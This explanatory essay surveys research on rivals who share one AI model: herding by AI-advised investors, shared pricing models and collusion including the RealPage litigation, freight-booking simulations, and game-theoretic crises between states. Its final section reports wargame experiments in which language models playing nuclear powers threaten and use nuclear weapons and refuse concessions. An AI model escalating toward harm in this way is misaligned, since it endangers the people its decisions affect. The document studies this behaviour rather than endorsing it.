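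The same prices became more useful to people without advanced AI, because they now reflected analysis of public records that those people couldn't do themselves. The information in the price rose by about 36 percent for them, but fell by about 13 percent for someone who already had the analysis. This may help to reconcile the outage studies, because share prices could become more informative overall, as Cheng and colleagues found, while reflecting fewer independent discoveries.

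Shimao found a small effect of this kind in actual language models. Given the same company data and the same private estimate of its next earnings, GPT-6.1 Sol adjusted its forecast about 6 percent less than the older GPT-5.2. The test used 50 cases, and neither it nor Shimao's market model covers crashes.

AI traders can also create price swings without any false news. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built markets in which a share's fundamental value was always 14 units of cash, based on its expected dividends and the interest rate. Most of the markets contained 20 copies of one model. The AI traders expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Bubbles were smaller under instructions meant to suppress these habits and larger under instructions that encouraged them. A provider that gives all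 its clients' agents the same standing instructions could therefore affect a whole market without changing the model.

Mixing models doesn't necessarily calm a market. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models and found that markets with several of them could behave very differently from one another and swing widely without an outside shock. Agents that successfully pursued their own profit sometimes made prices more volatile.

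### From similar trades to deeper falls

Once prices start to fall, selling can become a strategic complement, meaning that each investor's selling gives others more reason to sell, as happened in August 2007. Danielsson and Uthemann included this effect in a 2025 game-theoretic model. According to Kohli, they found that shared data, speed and strategic complementarities make crises faster and more severe when investors use AI.

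Meng and Chen try to put a number on the amplification. In their model, AI multiplies losses in a crisis by

M = 1 / (1 − r), with r = φρβ / λ′.

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how alike their signals are, β is how strongly AI predictions feed back into the values they predict, and λ′ is how far trades move prices. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make a loss 18 to 54 percent larger. If β is zero, r is also zero, and similar signals add to ordinary volatility without amplifying crises.

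Meng and Chen estimate β at 0.28 from how slowly gaps between prices and estimated values close, but they acknowledge that ordinary learning by investors could produce the same pattern. The role of λ′ is harder to accept. In the model, trades move prices less as AI spreads, which would normally mean the market can absorb selling more easily, but the multiplier rises because λ′ is in the denominator. Meng and Chen call λ′ market depth in some places and the inverse of market depth in others.

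Its holdings data are more useful. Meng and Chen measured how similar the portfolios of large American investment managers were, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions of the same shares. Average similarity was 0.089 from 2013 to late 2016 and 0.100 from then to 2022. This 12 percent rise was in actual holdings, unlike the 42 percent rise in their other paper, which was in simulated portfolios. Similarity reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

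The data don't show which managers used AI, and even the second period began six years before ChatGPT. Index funds could again explain part of the rise, and so could the growth of a few very large companies. Meng and Chen try to isolate AI's effect with a measure based partly on how much each manager had invested in the 50 most widely held shares before 2016. But the portfolio of a manager who already owned popular shares would probably have become more like other managers' portfolios as those shares grew, with or without AI. The paper's figures for intraday price movements during past crashes come from its model, so they aren't evidence that the model is right.

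### Risk rules that sell together

Kohli's simulation separates similar opinions from similar automatic rules for limiting clients' losses. One such rule sets a volatility target. If a client's target is 12 percent a year and measured volatility rises to 24 percent, the rule halves the client's shareholding. Clients whose services measure volatility in the same way will all sell at about the same time, and their sales make prices more volatile. Another rule halves a client's holding after a 15 percent loss. These rules create the same danger that portfolio insurance did in 1987.

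The simulation adds AI-advised clients to a market of 20 large American companies, using share returns from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, these clients hold 5 percent of the market, half of them have volatility targets, and 30 percent have the loss rule. Kohli finds that their trades push the market down by at least 1.41 percent in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, rising to 2.16 percent if they hold 15 percent of the market. These losses are 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as under an older kind of automated adviser, which gives the same advice but reviews clients once a month on staggered dates.

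Kohli then tested several remedies on identical simulated markets.

| Change | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten providers | +0.2% |
| Make advice much more personal | +6% |
| Add a lot of random noise to each client's advice | +12% |
| Spread each order over five days | −24% |
| Limit AI-driven trading on days of heavy one-sided flow | −35% |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
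| Spread orders, limit trading and vary the settings together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. Spreading out orders was the more effective part against the loss rule. Varying the settings helped more with volatility targets, because selling more slowly can't change a rise in volatility that every client sees at once.

Changing providers has so little effect because opinions in this model are mostly about which shares are better than others. A client who likes one company sells another to buy it, so shared opinions concentrate trading in particular shares without causing clients to sell the whole market. The result would probably change if one provider's model became pessimistic about shares in general, and Kohli tested something close to this. The market fell by up to 1.05 percent when false information reached only the largest provider, which had 80 percent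 of clients, and by 0.19 percent when it reached only one of ten equal providers. Dividing clients among providers didn't help when the false information reached all of them.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI-advised clients holding 10 percent of the market. These clients deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points, or by 2.52 points with the combined remedy. In 2008 they slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they sold early in the long decline and began buying again before it ended. These results suggest that AI-advised investors pose more danger in fast crashes than in long declines.

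The simulated clients follow formulas instead of consulting real language models, and their share of the market is assumed. The simulation represents other investors only by a rule for how far a trade moves the price. In reality, some would buy when forced selling made shares cheap, while others might see the selling coming and sell first. The 63 percent figure is a good reason to test varied risk rules, but a supervisor can't use it to estimate how much those rules would achieve.

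### Supervisors' warnings and proposed remedies

Supervisors began warning about AI-driven herding before there was much evidence of it. The European Securities and Markets Authority issued a warning in 2023, followed by the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board in 2024, and the Bank of England in April 2025. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, said in November 2024 that a lack of consistent data made the dangers of AI use hard to monitor. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes the Board as adding that authorities had "an even more limited view" of less regulated institutions.

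*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no studies of how large numbers of these agents affect a market, and called for simulations before firms deploy the agents. Kohli describes AI-run wealth management as still small. By contrast, ChatGPT already creates measurable market-wide risk according to He, but the outage evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

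Ordinary volatility might not reveal the problem. In Kohli's simulation, the market's yearly volatility was 19.5 percent without AI-advised clients and 19.7 percent when they held 15 percent of the market. Kohli proposes an index that combines the total trading of AI-advised clients with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. Across simulated economies, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in later tail losses, while the concentration of providers explained none. Advisory firms could add up their clients' trades under encryption, so a supervisor would see the total but no individual's trades.

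Meng and Chen want stress tests that simulate many institutions' AI systems making the same mistake at once. They also calculate that lowering the correlation between AI signals from 0.7 to 0.3 would reduce their crisis multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. But Ross and colleagues found that capable models react alike whoever makes them. If so, moving clients to other providers wouldn't achieve this drop in correlation. Ross and colleagues propose that regulators audit how similarly groups of models behave, in addition to testing each model separately.

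Simulations give conflicting results on whether slowing trades down helps. In Meng and Chen's simulation, a delay on trading made crashes worse because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders couldn't replace them. In Kohli's, spreading orders over several days helped, but other investors in that model can't withdraw in response. Meng and Chen got their best result, a 26 percent reduction in volatility, by limiting how far institutions could rely on AI instead of human judgment.

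In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) favour limits on how many institutions depend on any single model. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They prove that adding more agents built on one model can't average away a fault in that model, and that monitoring can't prevent harm from irreversible actions that no review can intercept. Their numbers are only illustrative. Kohli's results support such limits where one provider's model fails, but suggest the limits would do little about risk rules that make everyone sell together.

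## Rival firms that take prices and strategy from the same model

Similar trades hurt investors because each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Firms that set prices, by contrast, usually gain when their rivals charge more. A shared model that leads every firm to charge more can therefore raise their profits at their customers' expense. But when the same firms decide which market to enter or how much to build, acting alike can hurt them, as it does investors.

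### Why matching prices can pay

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings. If both charge a high rent, each lets 100 flats at a monthly profit of $600 per flat, or $60,000 in total. If only one cuts its rent by $100, it lets 140 flats and earns $70,000, while the other lets 60 and earns $36,000. If both cut, each lets 105 flats and earns $52,500.

Each landlord wants to undercut the other, but both are worse off if both do. If both follow a model that recommends the high rent, they keep their $60,000. The model needs no special information about demand, as long as it stops them from undercutting each other. Each could still earn $10,000 more by ignoring the recommendation, the kind of temptation that broke the plan to let only three firms enter. Fear of a later price war can keep both landlords following the recommendation, and so can software that applies the recommended rent by default.

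Prices are usually strategic complements, because a landlord who raises the rent loses fewer tenants if rival landlords have raised theirs too. A forecast that rents will rise can therefore be self-fulfilling if enough landlords act on it.

### Shared mistakes in personalised prices

Firms can gain from having similar models even if they never agree on a price. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) study two firms that sell the same product and decide whether to offer each customer a discount. Some customers would pay the full price, and the rest will buy only at a discount. Each firm uses a model to predict which kind a customer is, and both firms know how accurate the models are and how often they make the same mistakes. A customer who gets two equal offers picks a firm at random. If the offers differ, a customer willing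 to pay full price usually takes the cheaper one, but pays the higher price with probability σ, perhaps because comparing prices takes effort.

As long as both firms follow their models and the models are imperfect, more similar mistakes raise the firms' profits if

σ < (Rθ − 1) / [2θ(R − 1)].

Here θ is the share of customers who would pay the full price, and R is the profit on a full-price sale divided by the profit on a discounted one.

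The condition weighs a gain on customers who would pay full price against a loss on customers who need a discount. When the models' predictions differ for a full-price customer, one firm offers an unnecessary discount and usually wins the sale. When the predictions match, neither firm undercuts the other, and on average the two earn more between them. But if the customer needs a discount, similar mistakes can lose the sale because both firms may fail to offer one. The gain is larger when customers compare prices carefully and full-price sales are much more profitable than discounted ones.

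For example, suppose a full-price sale earns $30, a discounted sale earns $10, three quarters of customers would pay full price, and σ is 0.1. The condition holds because the limit is about 0.42.

| | Separate models, each right 70% of the time | Shared model, right 70% of the time | Shared model, right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit per customer in the market | $8.88 | $9.88 | $9.00 |
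| Full-price customers who pay the full price | 53% | 70% | 60% |
| Discount-only customers who get no discount | 9% | 30% | 40% |

The firms earn more with a shared model that is right 60 percent of the time than with separate models that are right 70 percent of the time. Whether both use the shared model or both use separate ones, neither firm would gain by switching alone, so they could settle on either arrangement. Jo and colleagues prove that such cases exist whenever σ is below the limit, and that consumers always lose as the models' mistakes become more alike. In the hiring model, shared mistakes hurt the employers themselves, whereas here they hurt the firms' customers.

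To test the idea, Jo and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of Californian census records. The models predicted who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for who would pay full price. Random forests, a flexible method, were more accurate, but logistic regressions, a simpler one, made more similar mistakes. Both firms earned more with the less accurate method when full-price sales were much more profitable and customers were sensitive to price. They calculated the profits from their theoretical model, so this doesn't show that real firms choose models this way. They suggest that if a firm did knowingly pick a worse model to match its rival's, courts could treat that as evidence of collusion.

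### Better demand forecasts and collusion

An accurate oracle can also break up a cartel. *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion* (O’Connor and Wilson, 2019), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, models two firms that try to keep prices high together. Each sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has collapsed or its rival has undercut it. To deter cheating, the firms start a temporary price war whenever either sells nothing, so they sometimes start one when neither has cheated.

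In the model, demand collapses only when two separate shocks coincide, and AI lets both firms predict one of them. When that shock is absent, a firm that sells nothing knows its rival has cheated. The firms can also agree on a lower price for periods of weak demand. Both abilities make collusion more profitable and can make it possible where it wasn't before.

But the forecast also reveals the best time to cheat. In a simpler example, suppose continuing to collude is worth 6 million to each firm. The market's total profit this period will be 20 million if demand is strong and 2 million if it is weak, with equal probability. A firm that undercuts its rival takes all of this profit instead of half. Without a forecast, it expects to gain 5.5 million, which is less than the 6 million it would lose. If an oracle forecasts strong demand, the expected gain rises to 10 million and undercutting becomes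 profitable.

O'Connor and Wilson find that either effect can be stronger, depending on the market. Consumers gain if AI makes collusion collapse, but lose if it makes collusion possible. In their main numerical version, AI raised profits and left consumers worse off wherever firms could collude both with and without it. Their model assumes that both firms see the same forecast and know that they do, as they would with a shared oracle.

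### The RealPage case

The best-known real example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. A 2022 ProPublica investigation brought it to wide attention. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) calls RealPage the largest American supplier of such software for ordinary rental flats. It alleges that two of the company's three products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and that rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. It also alleges that landlords who used the software met to discuss pricing, and that they and RealPage knew the software would align their prices.

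Estimates of the effect on rents vary widely. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that tenants in buildings using pricing algorithms paid about $70 a month more because of coordination. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the figure at about $25. Both estimates depend on a model of what landlords would have charged independently. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings with the software cut rents more readily when demand was weak, so part of its effect probably came from better forecasting.

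The government sued RealPage in August 2024, added six property managers in January 2025, and settled with RealPage that November. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use rival landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and cuts. A monitor will check compliance for three years. One of the landlords, LivCor, consented to its own final judgment (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*).

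Renters had brought their own suits from late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A court has approved the settlements of those suits too, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover tenants of buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

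Other cases continue. Four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and injunctions, but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District's own suit, and Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* gives no new one. A federal judge has temporarily blocked a New York ban on rent-setting software. The judge thought RealPage "marginally" likely to win its claim that the ban restricts free speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York wants the judge to reconsider, which RealPage opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

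RealPage is an imperfect test of what a shared model does by itself. The alleged scheme also involved private data, rules that favoured higher rents, and meetings. Nobody has separated the effects of these from the effect of sharing a model. The federal settlement deals mainly with those other features and still lets competing landlords use the same software. If Jo and colleagues are right, models trained only on old or public data could still weaken competition by making similar mistakes.

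### Demand forecasts and how much to produce

When firms decide how much to produce, a shared forecast can help both them and their customers. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) models a market of many small firms that must hire workers before they know how strong demand will be. Without a forecast, each firm plans for average demand. A firm with an accurate forecast can produce more when demand is strong and less when it is weak. But as more firms do this, their extra output lowers prices in strong periods and their reduced output raises prices in weak ones, so each firm gains less from the forecast.

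In one of Gans's examples, if strong and weak demand are equally likely, the figures are as follows.

| Firms with the forecast | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Extra profit from having the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one | 0.50 | 1.50 | 25% |
| Half | 0.60 | 1.40 | 16% |
| All | 0.67 | 1.33 | 11% |

The forecast loses more than half its value as every firm gets it, but the firms are still better off than with no forecast. Consumers gain too, because firms produce more when customers most want the product. In other markets, the results differ. If output rises only slowly as firms add workers, adoption raises average prices, and in extreme cases consumers lose in the short run. If output rises quickly, firms without the forecast lose. Gans finds that adoption generally lowers prices in the long run, when firms can also change their equipment.

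The firms in the table allow for each other's response. Suppose instead that every firm has the forecast but plans for prices of 0.50 and 1.50, as if nobody else had it. They all overreact, and the prices turn out to be 0.75 and 1.25. Their average profit is the same as it would have been without any forecast. The ten firms in the entry market did much worse by ignoring each other, because a firm must either enter a market or stay out, whereas Gans's firms can adjust their output by small amounts.

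### Whether models give rivals the same strategy

Advice about products can defeat itself, as a forecast about market entry can. If ten rivals follow an oracle's advice to launch the same unusual product, the product will no longer be unusual, and they will have to compete on price.

One large experiment suggests that models give different companies similar advice. A team led by Esade Business School summarised the study in *Harvard Business Review*, and Rogelberg (2026) describes it in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The team gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, business dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether to use technology to replace workers or to assist them. Over 15,000 simulations, the models usually clustered around the same answer, even though the companies' situations differed. The team called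 this "trendslop" because the answers seemed to follow whatever was fashionable in management writing.

Agreement alone doesn't prove the advice was bad, since one answer may suit most companies. The dilemmas were also very broad, and two rivals that both decide to think long-term can still make different products. The study is therefore better evidence that models have strong general preferences than that their clients will make the same moves in a particular market.

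Firms' strategies may also diverge as their models learn from experience. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which each firm delegates its strategy to its own AI agent. The agent chooses from a huge catalogue of business models, predicts the results, and learns from what happens, but it never sees what the options it didn't choose would have earned. The paper proves that the agents eventually predict the results of their own choices almost perfectly, and that each agent's choice is the best one given its beliefs. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Firms can end up in separate, profitable niches that their rivals don't want to copy.

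But the agents may still be wrong about anything they haven't tried. If an agent wrongly expects a new service to lose money, it never offers the service and never discovers the mistake. A manager could restart the search by adding a new idea to the catalogue, but has little reason to do so while profits are high. The agents in this model are private, and a shared oracle could make the problem worse. If it wrongly advised every client against the new service, no firm would try it and show the others that it works.

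### A freight market that partly corrects itself

Prices and limited capacity can undo some of the crowding if firms choose repeatedly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 companies that used language models to choose among 20 road hauliers every day for 30 days. Each company ranked three hauliers, and if its first choice was full, its load went to its next choice. Hauliers that turned work away raised their prices.

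In the main setting, where every company used GPT-5.4 mini and saw all 20 hauliers, the three most popular hauliers received 79 percent of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month their share had settled at 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if the companies had chosen at random. In one run, the initial favourite's share fell from 74 to about 12 percent as its price climbed to the maximum. Ezaki and colleagues found that demand spread mainly because hauliers filled up, while rising prices determined how quickly it spread. As demand spread, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and the companies' gains from trade halved.

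The concentration didn't always fade. In a larger set of runs, the top three hauliers' final share ranged from about a third to more than 60 percent, mostly because the simulated markets started with different hauliers. Dividing the companies among GPT, Claude and Gemini made no statistically clear difference, because all three models initially favoured the same haulier.

Showing each haulier's remaining capacity worked much better. It cut the top three's share from 46 to 29 percent and doubled the companies' gains. The figures updated during the day, so companies that chose later could see which hauliers were filling up. Every company also had a second choice and decided again each morning, unlike firms in a market they enter only once.

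### Moore's law as a shared forecast

Rivals can also use a forecast to coordinate their plans. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers came to plan around this forecast, which became known as Moore's law.

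Moore's law could coordinate chipmakers and their suppliers because their investments were strategic complements. A chipmaker can't produce smaller components without new machines, and suppliers won't develop those machines unless several chipmakers will be ready to buy them. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps listing the tools and materials it would need to keep up with the law. A company that planned for slower progress risked falling behind its rivals, while planning for much faster progress would have meant waiting for suppliers. Moore later called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

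The forecast couldn't have done this alone. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so firms had good reasons to shrink them anyway, and we can't rerun the industry's history without the forecast. Belief in it also couldn't overcome rising costs and physical limits. By 2015 Intel was taking about two and a half years to produce each new generation, and the last of the international roadmaps appeared in 2016.

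In the chip industry, the effect of a shared forecast depends on the decision it informs. Memory-chip makers benefit from developing the next technology at the same time as their rivals. But when they expected strong demand, they have repeatedly expanded production together and then faced a glut.

### How much variety private context restores

Real firms would give the oracle different costs, data and instructions, so they might get different advice, but only if those differences were large enough to change the answer. Even when the ten firms had different entry costs, they all still entered if the forecast was high enough.

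Rewording the question seems to help least. Rogelberg reports that the models in the "trendslop" study often kept their preferences when the researchers changed the wording or asked for pros and cons. Private data may not help much either if the data describe similar customers. The simpler census models made similar mistakes even though they were trained on different people's records.

The freight simulation gives better evidence, because its companies had different loads and five different priorities, such as low cost or reliability. These differences didn't prevent the rush on the first day, but they mattered more once prices had diverged. In the last week of one run, companies that cared most about cost chose hauliers charging an average of 0.50, while those that wanted reliability chose hauliers charging 1.48. In another run, however, one haulier still received 58 to 68 percent of first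 choices from three of the five groups.

Giving the companies different options had a larger effect. When each GPT-advised company saw a random list of ten or fewer hauliers, the top three's final share was between 26 and 31 percent, compared with 43 percent when everyone saw all 20. Much of this drop occurred because a company can't choose a haulier that isn't on its list. The same would apply to firms whose licences, locations or skills keep them out of each other's markets. When Claude advised the companies, the top three's share stayed between 25 and 31 percent whatever the length of the list, so the choice of model can matter too.

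None of these experiments used real firms' confidential records, though doing so would test the objection most directly. A firm could run a rough version of this test by replacing its own details with what it knows about a rival and asking the model the same question. If the advice stays the same, the rival can probably get it too.

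## Rival states that consult the same model

A firm that follows bad advice loses money and can usually try again, but two governments in a crisis may not get another chance. A shared forecast can divide them or help them reach agreement, depending on what they are fighting over, what each is hiding, and whether striking first would give an advantage.

### A game of chicken

Suppose two states, A and B, have sent warships towards the same strait, and each must decide whether to stand firm or yield. This is a game of chicken. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

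| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A stands firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Standing firm is the better choice only if the rival yields, so it is a strategic substitute. If both states receive an oracle's forecast that the rival will yield, both stand firm and get nothing. If both receive a forecast that the rival will stand firm, both yield and get 6 each, the best joint result in the table. Both forecasts are false, but the second prevents the disaster that the first causes. The pessimistic forecast works only while neither state knows that its rival received it too. A state that found out would expect the rival to yield, and would do better by standing firm.

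In a standoff between two states, a published forecast can come true if it specifies which one will win. If both states read that A will stand firm and B will yield, neither gains by acting differently. The opposite forecast would also come true. Publishing either forecast in effect settles the dispute, so the state forecast to lose has good reason to declare in advance that it will ignore the oracle.

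With no oracle, the only stable rule that both states can share is for each to yield two times in three. They then average 4.67 each and collide one time in nine. An oracle that advises each state privately can raise that average. Suppose it chooses with equal probability among three plans: both yield, only A yields, or only B yields. If both states obey, each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3, or 5, and they never collide. A state advised to stand firm knows that its rival has been advised to yield, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding. A state advised to yield knows that its rival is equally likely to yield or stand firm, so it can expect 4 by obeying and 3.5 by standing firm. Neither state can gain by disobeying if the other obeys, so the advice is a correlated equilibrium.

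States might still disobey. The plan works only if each state's advice stays secret from the other, and spies might uncover it. In a third of cases the oracle advises both to yield, and if both find this out, each is tempted to stand firm. Even if the advice stays secret, a state advised to yield does better by standing firm if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that a rival advised to stand firm will back down anyway. Governments also care about things the payoffs leave out, such as how voters and other rivals will view a retreat. And they would have to trust a company that is probably subject to one side's laws.

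Partial obedience can be worse than no advice. If states advised to yield stood firm a quarter of the time, about as often as laboratory players ignored the best advice, they would collide in 19 percent of crises and average a payoff of only 3.9. A nuclear collision would be far worse than the zero in the table, so states would have more reason to obey advice to yield, but each act of disobedience would also be more dangerous.

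### Bargaining over the chance of victory

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars recur. War is costly for both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If A's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth p − 0.1 to A and (1 − p) − 0.1 to B. Both should therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gives A between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1. This range exists whatever p is, as long as the two states agree on p.

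If each state puts its own chance of victory at 0.7, each demands at least 0.6 of the territory. The demands add up to 1.2, so no deal satisfies both. Now suppose both accept an oracle's forecast that A has a 0.55 chance of victory. A will settle for 0.45 or more. B, whose chance is 0.45, will settle for 0.35 or more, which leaves A up to 0.65. Any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 is better for both than war.

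The states can settle even if they only partly believe the forecast. If each moves its own estimate halfway towards the oracle's, exactly one division is acceptable to both, with 0.525 for A, and the range widens if they move further. A shared error can also keep the peace, though it can leave one side worse off. If the oracle wrongly put A's chance at 0.75, the two could still settle, but B would get between 0.15 and 0.35, when fighting would actually have been worth 0.35 to it, and nobody would discover the mistake because there would be no war.

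Even if the two states agree on the odds, they still have to haggle within the range. *TASRA* (2023) proposes experiments in which one AI mediator suggests messages to both sides and sometimes offers them a contract. It warns that a side may walk away if the plan looks bad according to that side's own beliefs. A mediator could avoid this by offering terms that work like a bet, which would appeal to both sides because they disagree, though only one of them can be right.

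Fearon's explanation of why rational states fight also shows the limits of a shared oracle. States that lack information could in principle avoid war by telling each other what they know, but they have secrets and reasons to lie about them. Suppose B has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of victory from 0.45 to 0.7. B now demands at least 0.6, while A still trusts the oracle and demands at least 0.45. These demands total more than 1, so there is no deal. B could reveal the weapon, but A might then find a defence against it. A also has reason to doubt the claim, since B would gain by making it even if it were false.

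Both states would also have an incentive to mislead the oracle. Each increase of 0.1 in A's forecast chance of victory moves the whole range of settlements by 0.1 in A's favour, so A gains by planting evidence of its strength and B by planting evidence of A's weakness. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that states routinely misrepresent their actions and preferences. This makes it hard to establish the facts a model would need. If each state suspects the other of corrupting the data, both may go back to their own estimates of 0.7.

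Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always commit to a bargain. Suppose both accept that A's chance of victory is 0.55 this year and will be 0.85 from next year. By fighting now, B can expect 0.35 of the territory's value. If it waits, A will demand at least 0.75 in every later year, leaving B at most 0.25. If the territory matters for eight years or more, B does better by fighting now, even if A would hand over all of it for the first year. A might promise to remain generous, but nobody could enforce the promise once A was stronger. Here an accurate shared forecast can make war more likely, because it removes B's hope that A's growth will stall.

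Fearon gave less weight to disputes over things that can't be divided, because states can usually trade concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots. An oracle could run such a draw, but the loser would still have to honour the result.

### Surprise attacks and predictable advice

When success depends on surprise, advice can defeat itself once a rival can reproduce it. Suppose an attacker can land in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one coast. A landing succeeds 80 percent of the time on an unguarded northern coast, 40 percent of the time on an unguarded southern coast, and never on a guarded one. The attacker's model recommends the north. The defender asks the same model where an attacker should land, gets the same answer and guards the north, so the landing fails even though nobody published the advice.

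The attacker's best plan is to land in the north with probability one third. The attack then succeeds about 27 percent of the time, whichever coast the defender guards. But the matching-pennies tests showed that language models without a random number generator tend to choose the option with the larger prize. If an attacker followed advice with this bias and went north 95 percent of the time, only 2 percent of attacks would succeed against a defender who guarded the north.

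An attacker can keep the defender from predicting its move by asking the model what odds to give each option, then drawing one in secret. The defender can calculate the same odds but can't exploit them. If the attacker's question included secret information, the defender can ask the model the same question with thousands of different guesses about that information. With an open model, which anyone can download, the defender can do this on its own computers without the developer knowing. With a commercial model, the provider may be able to see both sides' questions.

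### When a forecast of war fulfils itself

In a security dilemma, measures that one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Suppose each of two states gets 4 if neither arms and 2 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better to arm only if it thinks the chance of its rival arming is above one third. A published forecast that each state has a 40 percent chance of arming therefore leads both to arm, while a forecast of 30 percent leads both to refrain. Observers who see both states arm after the 40 percent forecast might conclude that the oracle had underestimated the danger.

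An arms race doesn't have to end in war. Fearon objects that if neither side wants to fight, we still have to explain why they can't reassure each other and strike a deal. One possible reason is an advantage to striking first. With the shared forecast of 0.55 for A, the smallest shares that the two states would accept add up to 0.8. If attacking first raises either side's chance of victory by more than 0.1, those minimum shares add up to more than 1, so no split is acceptable to both. Neither state can credibly promise to wait. If the oracle both states consult then forecasts that war is likely, each has reason to think the other is about to attack, and so to attack first.

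A warning can also prevent the attack it predicts, which makes intelligence work hard to judge. Suppose a model warns of an attack ten times, and the rival is planning one six of those times. The government mobilises every time, and the rival abandons five of the six plans. The record shows one attack and nine apparent false alarms, although only four were false. Retraining the model on that record would teach it to warn less often. Officials who trusted the record might stop mobilising, and the next planned attack would go ahead.

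In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on alert because it feared an Egyptian attack, and none came. In October it delayed full mobilisation until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack that spring, and such doubt is typical when a feared attack doesn't come. A fairer test of warnings would compare them with evidence of the rival's preparations, such as orders and fuel deliveries, but much of that evidence emerges years later or never.

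If the rival can query the same model, it may learn of the warning too. That could deter an attack that depended on surprise, but it could also provoke one if the rival takes the mobilisation for an offensive and strikes first.

### How models behave in simulated crises

The experiments on AI and war measure how models behave when they play governments or advise imaginary ones. They don't test what happens when real governments consult the same model.

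In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could depart from what they had announced. An accident rule sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

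At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

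The three games with the same model on both sides are the closest to rival states sharing an adviser.

| Model on both sides | Turn of first nuclear threat or use | Length of game (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 9 |

In the Claude game, one copy wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Its rival, a copy of the same model, may reason the same way. The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. Payne suggests that the Claude copies escalated quickly because each found the other's threats credible. But the GPT-5.2 copies also rated each other as highly credible, so this can't be the whole explanation. Each model played only one game against itself, and the Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different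 scenarios, so the results can't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

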